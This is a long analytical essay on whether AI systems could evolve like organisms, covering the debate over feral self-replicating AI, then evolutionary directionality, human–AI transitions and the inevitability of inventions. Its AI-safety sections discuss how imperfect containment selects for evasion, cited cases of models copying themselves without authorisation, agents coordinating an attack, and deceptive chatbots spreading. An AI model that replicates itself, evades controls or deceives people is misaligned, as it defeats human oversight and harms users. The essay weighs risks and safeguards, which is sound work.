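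Most of these techniques still belong to breeder scenarios. Müller and his co-authors worry about a shift to an ecosystem scenario. They point out that selfish replication there leads to cheating, parasitism and manipulation even in very simple systems.

AI systems that reproduce without human control could be dangerous before they reach human-level intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute (the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research), gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects. Rabies is a good counterexample to the idea that only a cleverer opponent can exploit us, but it is weaker evidence of a threat to civilisation, since it has never come close to wiping out its hosts.

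The institute's summary also argues that an efficient self-replicating system will "sooner or later" divert resources vital to human survival, because people and AI systems share some of the same resources. This follows only if nothing else stops the growth first. Tierra's programs multiplied until they filled the memory. A feral AI would likewise stop growing when it ran out of chips it could use, which might happen well before people ran short of food or power.

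Evolvable AI could adapt much faster than animals do because it could inherit acquired improvements and would not have to wait for a lucky mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this with bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics by picking up genes from unrelated bacteria. A language model could predict what a system lacks and similarly borrow it from elsewhere.

Guided variation also makes the outcome depend on the guide's purpose. If a language model rewrites an agent to fix its bugs, most of the changes will concern bugs. They will help the agent spread only if someone asked for that, the model already has that goal, or some changes happen to have that effect and selection favors them.

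Selection can quickly lead one family of agents to replace all the others. In the arithmetic market run by Pilgrim and colleagues, this happened within 25 rounds in eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, although the language model that rewrote the agents' prompts had no information about what the market paid for. It happened in none of the ten runs in which the program removed agents at random. The winning prompts included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". These agents were not feral, because a program outside the market copied them.

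### Does greater ability weaken control?

Müller and his co-authors think the comparison with domesticated animals is falsely reassuring. They argue that breeders selected for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which had no effect on people's ability to control the animals. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and a more able system may be harder to control.

This is not quite fair to breeders, who also selected directly for tameness. But the underlying point is sound, because selection for one trait can change another trait that nobody selected. The Price equation shows when this happens. Suppose, as an invented example, that three AI systems have ability scores of 1, 2 and 3 and leave that many copies, which inherit their traits exactly. Nobody selects for controllability, which averages 80 out of 100 at the start:

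| Controllability of the three systems, least able first | Average after one generation |
|---|---|
| 90, 80, 70 | 76.7 |
| 80, 80, 80 | 80 |
| 70, 80, 90 | 83.3 |

Selection for ability reduces controllability in the first row, leaves it unchanged in the second and improves it in the third. The outcome depends on how ability and controllability are correlated, which cannot be inferred from an argument about selection alone.

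The arithmetic market provides a real example of linked traits. Across 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, so selection for short answers destroyed accuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues chose a link researchers already knew about, and warn that others may be harder to anticipate.

Boudry replies that people have spent decades selecting chess computers for greater ability without making them any harder to control. That refutes the idea that ability and controllability *must* conflict. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so it has no way to resist control. An agent that can write code and use other computers would be a better test.

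### Why containment can select for evasion

Any imperfect control on reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help systems escape it. Müller and his co-authors take this lesson from antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Boudry agrees and thinks feral AI systems would probably be very hard to eliminate completely.

A control can still succeed without being perfect, if it eliminates the population before a resistant variant appears. Suppose that 1,000 copies of an unwanted program exist and that one new copy in every 10,000 happens to evade the control. The number of evaders to expect before the population dies out depends on how many copies each existing copy leaves:

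| Copies left by each copy, on average | New copies before extinction | Expected evaders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 99,000 | 9.9 |

In all three cases the control is imperfect and the original program is dying out. The strongest control would probably eradicate it, while the weakest would leave several evaders to start new populations. Smallpox is a real example of the first outcome, since it was eradicated even though vaccination never reached everybody. Boudry uses smallpox to make the opposite point, because it is the only infectious disease that humans have eradicated after centuries of effort.

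Guided variation, such as changes designed by a language model, would make containment harder. If one new copy in 100 evaded the control this way, even the strongest control in the table would let about ten through.

### Would feral AI resemble computer viruses?

Boudry doubts that escaped AI systems would end the world. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, but defenders have always caught up long before every computer was infected, and decades of this contest have produced no true catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He also thinks well-behaved AI systems would help people hunt down the escaped ones.

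Defenders have a reassuring record against computer viruses, but they have had little practice against software that improves through its own reproduction. Most viruses lack a source of variation, so human programmers usually write the better ones. A capable AI model should be easier to find than a virus, though, because it needs much scarcer hardware, while a virus can run on almost any laptop.

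A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, and so would feral AI for as long as people ran the power stations and made the chips. If machines could do that work, the comparison with parasites would also fail, and people would lose this protection. Boudry acknowledges an awkward precedent in the large animals that human hunters drove to extinction in the late Pleistocene, but answers that those animals had no intelligent defenders, while feral AI would face domesticated AI. That would help only if the domesticated systems were about as capable as the feral ones and stayed loyal.

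### The argument over precaution

Boudry published a condensed version of his objections as a commentary in July 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry responded in the same journal with *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They appealed to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, they concluded that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

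That goes further than the declaration, which asks only for cost-effective measures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that refusing a technology can also do harm. He blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution. But he allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The disagreement about precaution therefore matters mainly for more expensive measures.

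The reply also argues that even breeding could go wrong, because evaluators of complex AI systems will have to judge them by outward behaviour. Boudry answers again that breeders succeeded without understanding genetics. Statistical evidence supports the reply on this point. If a system behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system that people used a million times a day would fail about 300 times a day. Dog breeders could tolerate rare failures because a vicious dog harms only the people near it, whereas identical copies of an AI model all have the same flaw.

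The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think deceptive systems could gain leverage over people, which could let them reproduce with heritable variation. Boudry thinks language models only imitate the deception in their training texts. In biology, a deceiver gains something at another's expense, as a moth does when the markings on its wings mislead a predator. He argues that deception brings a deployed model no such gain, because its spread does not depend on deceiving anyone, and companies retrain models that misbehave.

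He is right that a deceptive answer is not by itself evidence of a selfish goal. But a model can spread because it deceives people, even if it has no goals. If a chatbot's false claims attract customers, its maker may well base the next version on it. Retraining prevents this only when the maker notices the false claims and objects to them.

### How close is uncontrolled reproduction?

Müller and colleagues cite two preprints as evidence that the threat is near. In the first, from 2025, AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting. Models in the second, from 2026, made unauthorised copies of themselves. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that neither result came from evolution, but say that such abilities make a transition to an ecosystem scenario possible.

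The ability to make a copy is necessary for that transition but not sufficient. While people try to stop it, the copy must keep running, make further copies and pass on differences that affect how many copies its descendants leave. A test that ends with one successful copy provides no evidence about these later steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI agents had coordinated an attack on Hugging Face the month before. Coordination is at most horizontal transmission, and natural selection would also require heritable differences that affected how many successors the agents left.

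Müller and his co-authors asked in their original paper whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for an immensely long time, while AI has always been domesticated. They replied that the comparison was about regulation, because people already knew how new diseases could reach humans and could have restricted those routes. On that reading, the comparison is a reason to prepare for feral AI but doesn't indicate how soon it might appear.

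### Measuring the risk

The institute's summary calls for "absolute and complete" central human control over the reproduction of AI systems. *Robot Evolution* proposed something similar for robots that evolve. They would reproduce only in a central facility, where staff could count them, test them for safety and shut down production in an emergency. A central facility suits robots because someone has to manufacture them, but it is too late to control the copying of AI models this way once their weights are public.

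Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest a more practical approach. They argue that regulators cannot apply the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until they have a reproducible way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls. They would examine the whole agent, including its memory and tools, for five properties. Three of the systems already described show how these can come apart:

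| Property | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes copies without human help | Yes | No, an outside program runs the search | No, people copy them |
| Passes on changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has a source of variation | Random mutation | Agents rewrite their code | People fine-tune and merge models |
| Is under selection | Yes, for memory and processor time | Yes, on benchmarks | Probably, through users' choices |
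| Can act on the outside world | No | No, it runs in isolation | Depends on the software around the model |

Tierra has four of the five properties and is harmless because it lacks the last. Giving web access to an agent that can copy itself also poses different risks from giving it to an ordinary agent. Assessing each property separately could therefore miss the dangerous combination.

Rana and Singh would also ban agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves without supervision. Developers would have to be able to revoke each variant of an agent, and would have to test in advance that it can be shut down in unfamiliar conditions. These rules are clear, but most are prohibitions and duties rather than measurable thresholds.

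Under another of their proposals, developers of high-impact agents would keep *lineage records* showing which prompts, memories, tools and model components each version inherited. If every copy were also recorded, an inspector could calculate the average number of further copies each one makes without human approval. If that average stayed above one outside a test environment, the population would grow without anyone's permission, even if the system was not very intelligent.

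## Does biological evolution have a direction?

AI agents that multiplied without anyone's permission would not necessarily become more intelligent. Some forecasters expect that they would, because they think evolution has always been heading towards intelligence. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil divided the history of the universe into six epochs. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* reports that they begin with physics and chemistry and end with the conquest of the universe. It also reports that, in Kurzweil's account, the growth of computing power leads to an irreversible turning point. Butler's succession of kingdoms was a similar progression.

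The most complex living things have become more complex over time. Life began with single cells and now includes octopuses and people. But this could have happened even if evolution never favoured complexity.

### A random walk that starts at a wall

In *The Evolution of Life on the Earth*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould calls the lowest possible complexity of a living thing the "left wall". Chemistry and physics made life begin close to this wall, so it had room to expand only toward greater complexity.

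To illustrate the effect, suppose that 16 lineages start at level 0, the lowest possible. At each step, half of the lineages at each level go up by one and the other half go down by one, except at level 0, where the other half stay where they are.

| Number of lineages at | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Level 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
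| Level 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Level 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Level 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average level | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.19 |

Above level 0, a lineage is as likely to lose complexity as to gain it. Average complexity rises only because no lineage can fall below level 0. If many lineages moved at random, the average would reach about 7.5 after 100 steps, and level 0 would still be the most common.

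The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea called this kind of change a *passive trend*. In a *driven trend*, most lineages tend to move in the same direction wherever they start. If three quarters of the moves in the example were upwards, nearly all the lineages would soon move away from the wall.

Gould thinks the trend toward complexity in the history of life as a whole is passive. Bacteria are still the most common form of life, and each person's gut contains more *E. coli* cells than there have ever been humans. Many parasites have prospered by becoming simpler. He also points out that life remained almost entirely single-celled for about five sixths of its history, which would be odd if complexity were generally an advantage.

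His argument is limited because people who ask about intelligence usually care about the most intelligent species, not the most common one. A passive process can raise that maximum too, as the lineage at level 4 shows, but it gives no reason to expect the rise to accelerate. In the example, the average takes about 400 steps to reach double its level at step 100.

We also can't use it to predict what the leading lineage will do next. McShea argued that if forces pushing intelligence upwards acted only on the least intelligent primate species, a species at the top, such as ours, would be as likely to lose intelligence as to gain more.

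### Telling passive trends from driven ones

Biologists use several tests to distinguish the two, and McShea developed or refined the main ones:

1. **Minimum.** Have the simplest members of the group become more complex as well? If so, the trend is probably driven, though some driven trends leave the minimum unchanged.
2. **Subclades.** When a group spreads out from a wall, most species bunch together at the simple end and a few form a long tail at the complex end. Researchers take a smaller group of related species from the tail and look at its shape. If it is lopsided in the same way, something is probably pushing those species upwards too. A symmetrical shape suggests a passive trend.
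3. **Ancestors and descendants.** Are descendants more complex than their ancestors more often than they are simpler? Roughly equal numbers suggest a passive trend.

The choice of ancestor matters for the last test. *Evolutionary Trends* explains that a very simple ancestor will probably have more complex descendants under either kind of trend, so the comparison has to start with an ancestor well above the wall. Fossils also rarely show which species descended from which, so researchers often have to infer the ancestors from a family tree.

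Life as a whole looks passive on the first test, since bacteria still exist. Results for particular groups are mixed. Gould cited two early studies, McShea's of mammal backbones and George Boyajian's of the seams in the shells of ammonites (extinct relatives of squid), and neither found a tendency towards complexity. Later work on backbones supports him less well. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* examined mammals and their extinct relatives, and rejected both a random walk and a long-term driven trend in favour of a series of distinct shifts. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* applied a test like McShea's and called the changes directional and sustained. Cyanobacteria may also have a driven trend in genome complexity, according to *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria*.

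A bias within some lineages does not make the whole history of life a driven trend. Some lineages may be biased towards complexity and others towards simplicity, while the group containing them all still spreads out passively.

Comparing only the beginning and end of a lineage can be misleading, as horses show. Their fossils show little overall change in size for the first 35 million years, when horses weighed between about 10 and 50 kilograms. Afterwards some lines grew larger, some stayed much the same and others shrank. Yet textbooks long presented horses as an example of steady growth, from a small forest animal to the modern horse. If a dwarf line had been the only survivor, this supposed trend would have been far less obvious.

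The recent rise in the abilities of leading AI models looks like a driven trend, because developers spend a great deal of money to make each model more capable than the last. They would have the same reasons to do so if animals had never become more complex. A forecast of AI abilities should therefore start from what developers want and can achieve, and the history of life adds very little to it.

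### Would evolution produce the same things again?

Evolution might still reach similar results repeatedly, even without a general tendency towards complexity. Gould thought it would not, at least for anything as specific as humans. He traced our existence to a long chain of events that could each have gone differently. *Pikaia*, a rare, small swimming creature, was the only member of our phylum found among the early animal fossils of the Burgess Shale in Canada. If its lineage had died out, there would be no animals with backbones. Without the asteroid or comet that struck the earth 65 million years ago, he wrote, dinosaurs would still be dominant.

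Biologists call this sensitivity to past events *historical contingency*. Gould imagined replaying the tape of life to see whether the same living world would evolve again, and regretted that nobody could perform the experiment.

Simon Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that replaying evolution would give much more familiar results. His evidence is *convergence*, in which lineages independently evolve similar features. The poisonous frogs of Madagascar closely resemble the poison-arrow frogs of the American tropics. Flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among theropods, the two-legged dinosaurs that gave rise to birds. He concludes that evolution has "surprisingly few choices" and suspects that even its major steps were very probable.

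Many of these lineages had a similar start, however. Conway Morris notes that theropods already walked on two legs and had feather-like coverings, which made flight easier to evolve. He then asks how likely theropods themselves were, and points to *Effigia*, a reptile from another group that looked remarkably like one. But *Effigia* was also a four-limbed land vertebrate, so the resemblance is some evidence of what reptiles tend to become but very little evidence of whether a replay of evolution would produce reptiles.

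A list of convergences leaves out the lineages that had the same opportunity and evolved differently. Estimating how probable an outcome is requires counting both the lineages that reached it and those that did not. Lists of inventions made independently by several people have the same problem. The count is especially unhelpful for technological intelligence because, although crows and octopuses are clever, only one lineage has built computers, and a single case is compatible with almost any probability.

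Gould and Conway Morris disagree less about broad features. Gould accepted that physics explains why the largest whales are heavier than elephants, and why elephants are heavier than anything that ever flew. He also thought an arms race between predators and prey could be predictable once it had begun. Whether evolution looks predictable therefore depends partly on how precisely one describes the outcome.

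### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 Richard Lenski of Michigan State University began an experiment that allows a small version of Gould's replay. He founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* describes how each population grows in its own container of sugary broth and how researchers move some of the bacteria to fresh broth every day. Every 500 generations, they also freeze samples that they can later revive. The populations have now passed 70,000 generations.

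The twelve populations changed in many of the same ways. They all came to grow faster than their ancestor in this broth, and their cells became larger. Lenski initially thought they were all following the same path, according to *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025).

The broth contains plenty of citrate to bind iron, but *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present. After about 15 years and more than 30,000 generations, cells in one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to do so. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the descendants of these cells became dominant in that population and then diversified. Minnich and Hovde, critics of the usual interpretation, confirm that no other population had evolved this ability after another 20 years.

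There were two likely explanations for the ability to use citrate: it might depend on a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or on a more ordinary mutation that worked only in cells with the right earlier mutations. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by reviving cells from different points in the successful population's history and letting them evolve again. Later cells were more likely to evolve citrate use, whereas a single rare mutation should have been equally likely in cells from any point. Blount and colleagues concluded that something in the population's earlier history had *potentiated* the change, or made it easier to achieve.

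*Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* gives a possible basis for such dependence: *epistasis*, in which the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. Suppose, as an invented example, that an ability needs two mutations and that each occurs in one new cell in 10 million. Both will occur together in only one new cell in 100 trillion. But if the first mutation has already spread through the population, one new cell in 10 million will gain the ability. The first mutation must have spread by luck or for some reason other than the ability, which did not yet exist.

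Conway Morris accepts that the contingency was genuine but calls it "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and *E. coli* in the wild can gain the ability from plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. Someone could easily have predicted that *some* bacterium would feed on citrate, but would almost certainly have been wrong about which container or what year.

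The plasmids also show that contingency matters less where lineages can borrow from one another. Lenski's populations are isolated, so when one succeeded, the other eleven gained nothing. AI developers constantly copy one another's methods, so an accidental discovery in one laboratory may soon spread to the others.

Evolution can depend on history and still be predictable. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* found frequent contingency together with strong similarities between populations. It points out that people use "contingent" both for unlikely events and for events that depend on an earlier event but are quite likely once it has happened. If the earlier event happens in every population, the later one may too.

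### Transitions to new kinds of individual

Forecasters who give up the idea that evolution progresses steadily may still think it advances in steps. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry (later a co-author of *Evolvable AI*) described a small number of *major transitions* in evolution, focusing mainly on changes in how living things store and transmit information. Many biologists now use a narrower definition, in which units that once reproduced independently become parts of a new individual that reproduces as a whole. For example, genes joined to form chromosomes, single cells gave rise to animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies.

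*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) calls it a category error to treat these transitions as the steps that human intelligence required. Biologists include a transition because it produced a new kind of individual, whether or not it led towards humans. The list includes beehives, for example, although humans did not descend from bees. The same objection applies to presenting the transitions as a numbered sequence that ends with AI.

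The list also includes only the partnerships that succeeded. Many others must have broken up or stayed loose, so we cannot use it to estimate how often a close partnership becomes a new individual. Most lineages never went through the later transitions. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, takes a more useful approach by stating general conditions for a transition, including reproduction, cooperation, heritable variation and the fusion of separate units. Even these conditions cannot be used to predict when a transition will happen. Turney notes that a transition may be likely in a very large population but only possible in a population of arbitrary size.

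### Could humans and AI become one individual?

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argues that people and their AI devices could soon meet such conditions. He distinguishes *fraternal* transitions, in which relatives join together, from *egalitarian* ones, in which unrelated partners join together. Cells with a nucleus arose from an egalitarian transition between two microbes. The difficulty in egalitarian transitions is heredity, because the new whole must pass on both partners and the way they work together.

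Rainey thinks outside conditions can supply this heredity at first, a process he calls *ecological scaffolding*. He demonstrates it with two strains of bacteria that differ only in whether they glow red or green. His laboratory filled 60 small wells with an equal mixture of the two, which looked yellow. Every 48 hours, the researchers kept the 30 communities closest to yellow, discarded the rest, and started two new communities from each survivor, each with about 100 of its cells. After 35 rounds, there were still yellow communities. When the researchers chose the survivors at random instead, the faster-growing green strain took over every well.

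The researchers kept the communities separate, chose which ones reproduced and transferred the samples, while the bacteria did nothing to stay together. Rainey predicts from theory that continued selection would eventually favour bacteria that maintained the mixture without help, but the experiment did not show this.

For humans, Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to carry an AI device and copy its contents onto their children's devices. Natural selection could then act on each person and device as a pair. He considers the objection that people have passed down hammers for millennia without merging with them. He argues that a hammer barely responds to its user, whereas an AI can learn from the user and change what the user does next.

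Rainey and Michael Hochberg developed the idea in the journal *PNAS* in 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes one possible future in which humans would supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the informational hub. As early signs, Rainey and Hochberg cite AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, and people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. They think it is hard to predict in what ways such a transition would be adaptive, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025).

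Unlike the microbes that formed the first complex cells, AI did not begin as an independent lineage. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, therefore proposes a further kind of transition, in which a lineage produces a new component and later inherits it. He warns that people could easily overlook such a transition because the component would first appear as a product or a tool. His best biological precedent is a few cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that can spread from one animal to another and have become lineages in their own right. They show that a body can give rise to a new lineage, but they are only a partial precedent because they remained parasites and did not become part of their hosts.

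Rainey describes three routes for AI:

- AI systems that do not reproduce could become permanent infrastructure and change which people have more children. The pair would still not reproduce as a unit.
- AI systems that reproduce by themselves could form partnerships with humans, as some microbes do with animals. This would require evolvable AI.
- Children could inherit AI systems shaped by their parents' use. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate.

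For the last route, Lewontin's conditions would have to hold for the pairs of people and AI systems, so children would have to inherit their own family's combination of the two. Genes already pass from parent to child, but there would also need to be a reliable rule for passing on the family's AI, and merely giving every child an AI would not provide one.

Current AI products change too quickly for this. Suppose a child receives a copy of a parent's AI and has a child 30 years later. If the manufacturer replaces the model every year, and each replacement keeps 90% of what the parent's use had contributed, about 4% will remain for the grandchild. Even if each replacement kept 99%, the share would fall to about 74%. Someone would have to preserve the inheritance deliberately, and companies have little reason to do so when they can sell everyone the same new model.

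Businesses may be a more plausible case. Rainey notes that they vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If an AI system contained a firm's routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge, its owners could copy it to a new site, recruit new staff and create a second firm much like the first. Restaurant chains already do something similar with manuals and training courses. Rainey expects that such firms would tend to hire and keep people who complied with the AI's routines.

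He also expects any completed transition to reduce the autonomy of its parts. In the first complex cells, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and having invented AI would not protect them. Hochberg is less worried, and says that many transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. However, a stable whole can still be bad for its parts.

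In 2023 Rainey called transitions between humans and AI devices "imminently realizable", but in 2026 he described his analysis of human–AI relations as speculative. A researcher could look for the beginnings of such a transition by checking whether children's AI systems resemble their parents' more than those of unrelated people, and whether differences between the systems affect how many children their users later have. When a company supplies the same model to millions of families, most of what is passed on cannot differ between those families.

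## Does technology follow a fixed sequence?

Richard Lenski can rerun bacterial evolution from frozen samples, but nobody can rerun the history of technology from 1800 to see whether the telephone is invented at the same time. Claims about where technology is bound to go therefore rest on indirect evidence. Some of these claims concern how fast technology improves, while others concern which inventions appear and in what order, and evidence for one kind may not support the other.

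### The law of accelerating returns

The best-known claim about speed comes from Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution and applies the same law to both:

1. Each stage of an evolutionary process provides better methods for creating the next stage, so progress speeds up exponentially.
2. As a process becomes more cost-effective, more resources go into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows.
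3. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits. A new method then replaces it and exponential growth continues.

Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles about every ten years. If the doubling time stayed at exactly ten years, the twenty-first century would bring about 14,800 years of progress at the 2001 rate. His figure is about 20,000 because he expects the doublings to come faster and faster.

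Nobody has a unit for progress in general. Kurzweil measures it by the gaps between "paradigm shifts", such as the first cells, the first humans and the World Wide Web. People remember recent changes better than old ones and divide them into more separate events, so the events on such a list tend to cluster shortly before the list was written. Someone writing in 1900 might have seen the same clustering around the telegraph, the telephone and the electric light.

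Computing gives him firmer evidence, because speed per dollar is easy to define. He plotted 49 famous calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The speed that $1,000 would buy doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. This trend continued through five technologies, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

The acceleration does not seem to have lasted. Developers train most AI models on graphics chips, and *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the speed per dollar of graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar buys 64 times as much speed after fifteen years, compared with about 33,000 times if speed per dollar doubled every year. The two studies measured speed differently, but that is unlikely to explain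 such a large gap. Growth was still exponential, as the first step of the law requires, but its rate was not rising.

Even a perfectly regular trend in speed or cost does not show what people will build or how they will use it. An economist in 1910 who had Kurzweil's curve could have estimated how much computing $1,000 would buy in 1960, but she could not have learned from it that computers would contain transistors, or that a television network would use one to predict the result of an American presidential election. Kurzweil himself points out that the Web did not exist ten years before he wrote. His curve is smooth partly because it does not distinguish between different computer designs.

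The cause of a trend also affects how far anyone can extrapolate it. Kurzweil mentions a suggestion from Randy Isaac of IBM that progress in chips might simply reflect the industry's expectations and goals. Kurzweil thinks the cause is deeper. But if chipmakers plan their factories around a target, the trend will last only as long as they can afford to meet it.

### Inventions that were bound to come

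The writer Kevin Kelly calls the whole system of tools, machines and ideas the *technium*, and thinks it has its own "biases and tendencies toward action" (quoted in The Common Reader). In *Convergence*, a chapter of his book *What Technology Wants* (2010), he puts this in a form that can be checked against evidence by claiming that if history ran again, the same general inventions would appear in roughly the same order. He argues that once the supporting technologies exist, someone else will take the next step if a given inventor doesn't.

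Kelly argues that only the general idea of a technology is inevitable. In his view, an electric bulb with a glowing filament was bound to come, but it didn't have to be oval or have a coil of tungsten. Historians have listed 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison, and their bulbs had different filaments, wires and bases. Kelly also writes that although new technologies will come, "the character of each technology is up to us."

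The thesis that technology follows a fixed sequence is hard to refute, since almost any invention looks inevitable if it is described loosely enough. The inventor Danny Hillis described to Kevin Kelly how ideas narrow down. Up to 10,000 people may see that electricity could provide light, 1,000 think of a glowing wire in a sealed bulb, 100 work out the details, ten build a lamp that works reliably, and one persuades the world to adopt it. The numbers are illustrative, but if they are roughly right, a forecaster can be confident that somebody will have the idea but has little hope of describing the product that people end up buying.

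The details can matter more than the general idea. During the Second World War, six isolated teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently found the four-factor formula, which helps engineers calculate what a nuclear chain reaction needs. Four teams treated it as mere theory, while two used it in experiments, and one of those two built the bomb. *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009), an earlier version of Kelly's chapter, gives a peacetime example. A Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented a transistor two months after Bell Labs, but France was investing in nuclear power rather than its telephone system, so Westinghouse saw no market for transistors there and closed the laboratory.

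### Simultaneous invention

Kelly's main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 cases. At least six men, for example, claimed to have invented the electric railway, which Ogburn and Thomas suggested was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. They concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, though nobody can know them in advance.

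Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated *and* enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. That attention depends on funding, fashion and social needs, so this version leaves more room for choice than "inevitable" suggests.

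As with biological convergence, a list of repeated discoveries can't show how common they are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that also counted discoveries made only once. About 2–3% of scientific papers seem to involve a simultaneous discovery. Between 1998 and 2014, the American patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equivalent to about 0.02% of successful applications.

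The figures are much higher for famous inventions. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) examined about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. In 105 cases (55%), more than one person had described a workable version or made a serious attempt to build one. In 72 cases (38%), more than one person had succeeded or come close. Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries. Potter suspects that his figures are higher than Clancy's because important problems attract more inventors.

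### How much repetition would chance produce?

Repeated discoveries would occur even if discovery were a lottery. Suppose that a field contains 1,000 possible discoveries and 1,000 researchers, each of whom makes one discovery at random without knowing what the others have found. The average number of discoverers per discovery is then 1. The share of discoveries with exactly *k* discoverers closely follows the *Poisson distribution*,

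P(*k*) = *m*ᵏ e⁻ᵐ / *k*!

where *m* is the average. With *m* = 1, it gives these results:

| Number of discoverers | Share of possible discoveries |
|---|---|
| None | 36.8% |
| One | 36.8% |
| Two | 18.4% |
| Three | 6.1% |
| Four or more | 1.9% |

About 26% of the possible discoveries have more than one discoverer, and 37% have none, so a historian would never hear of them. Among the discoveries that somebody did make, 42% would have more than one discoverer, slightly more than the 38% in Potter's stricter count. The amount of repetition in the history books is therefore compatible with more than a third of possible discoveries never being made.

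If discoveries were close to inevitable, far more of them should be made more than once. With an average of five discoverers per possible discovery, fewer than 1% of possible discoveries would go unmade, and about 97% of the rest would have more than one discoverer.

Kelly cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who found that historical lists of repeated discoveries fit a Poisson distribution. Kelly takes this as a sign that inventors are interchangeable, as they would be if the inventions had to happen. Simonton interpreted this fit very differently in 1978. He argued in *Select Publication Abstracts* that discoveries are improbable enough that a large proportion fail altogether, so progress is "to a large measure indeterminate". The following year he tested three explanations on 579 repeated discoveries. Chance explained them best, followed by the spirit of the times, then individual genius.

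The lottery is too simple because researchers read one another's work and often drop a problem once somebody else has solved it, as the mathematician Jacques Hadamard recorded in a notebook. Many would-be repeats therefore never appear on anyone's list, and the true average could be well above 1.

Discoveries also differ in how easy or attractive they are. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched over 40 million journal articles for papers that had independently displaced the same earlier work. They found that breakthroughs tend to come as multiple discoveries, which supports Merton, but that discoveries with many independent discoverers were more common than the Poisson model predicts.

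Some discoveries may never be made even if the number of discoverers per discovery has a long tail. Suppose that half of all possible discoveries have an average of 1.9 discoverers and the other half only 0.1, so that the overall average is still 1. Compared with a case where every discovery has an average of 1, the share with four or more discoverers rises from 1.9% to 6.3%. The share that nobody makes also rises, from 37% to 53%, because most discoveries in the second half are never made.

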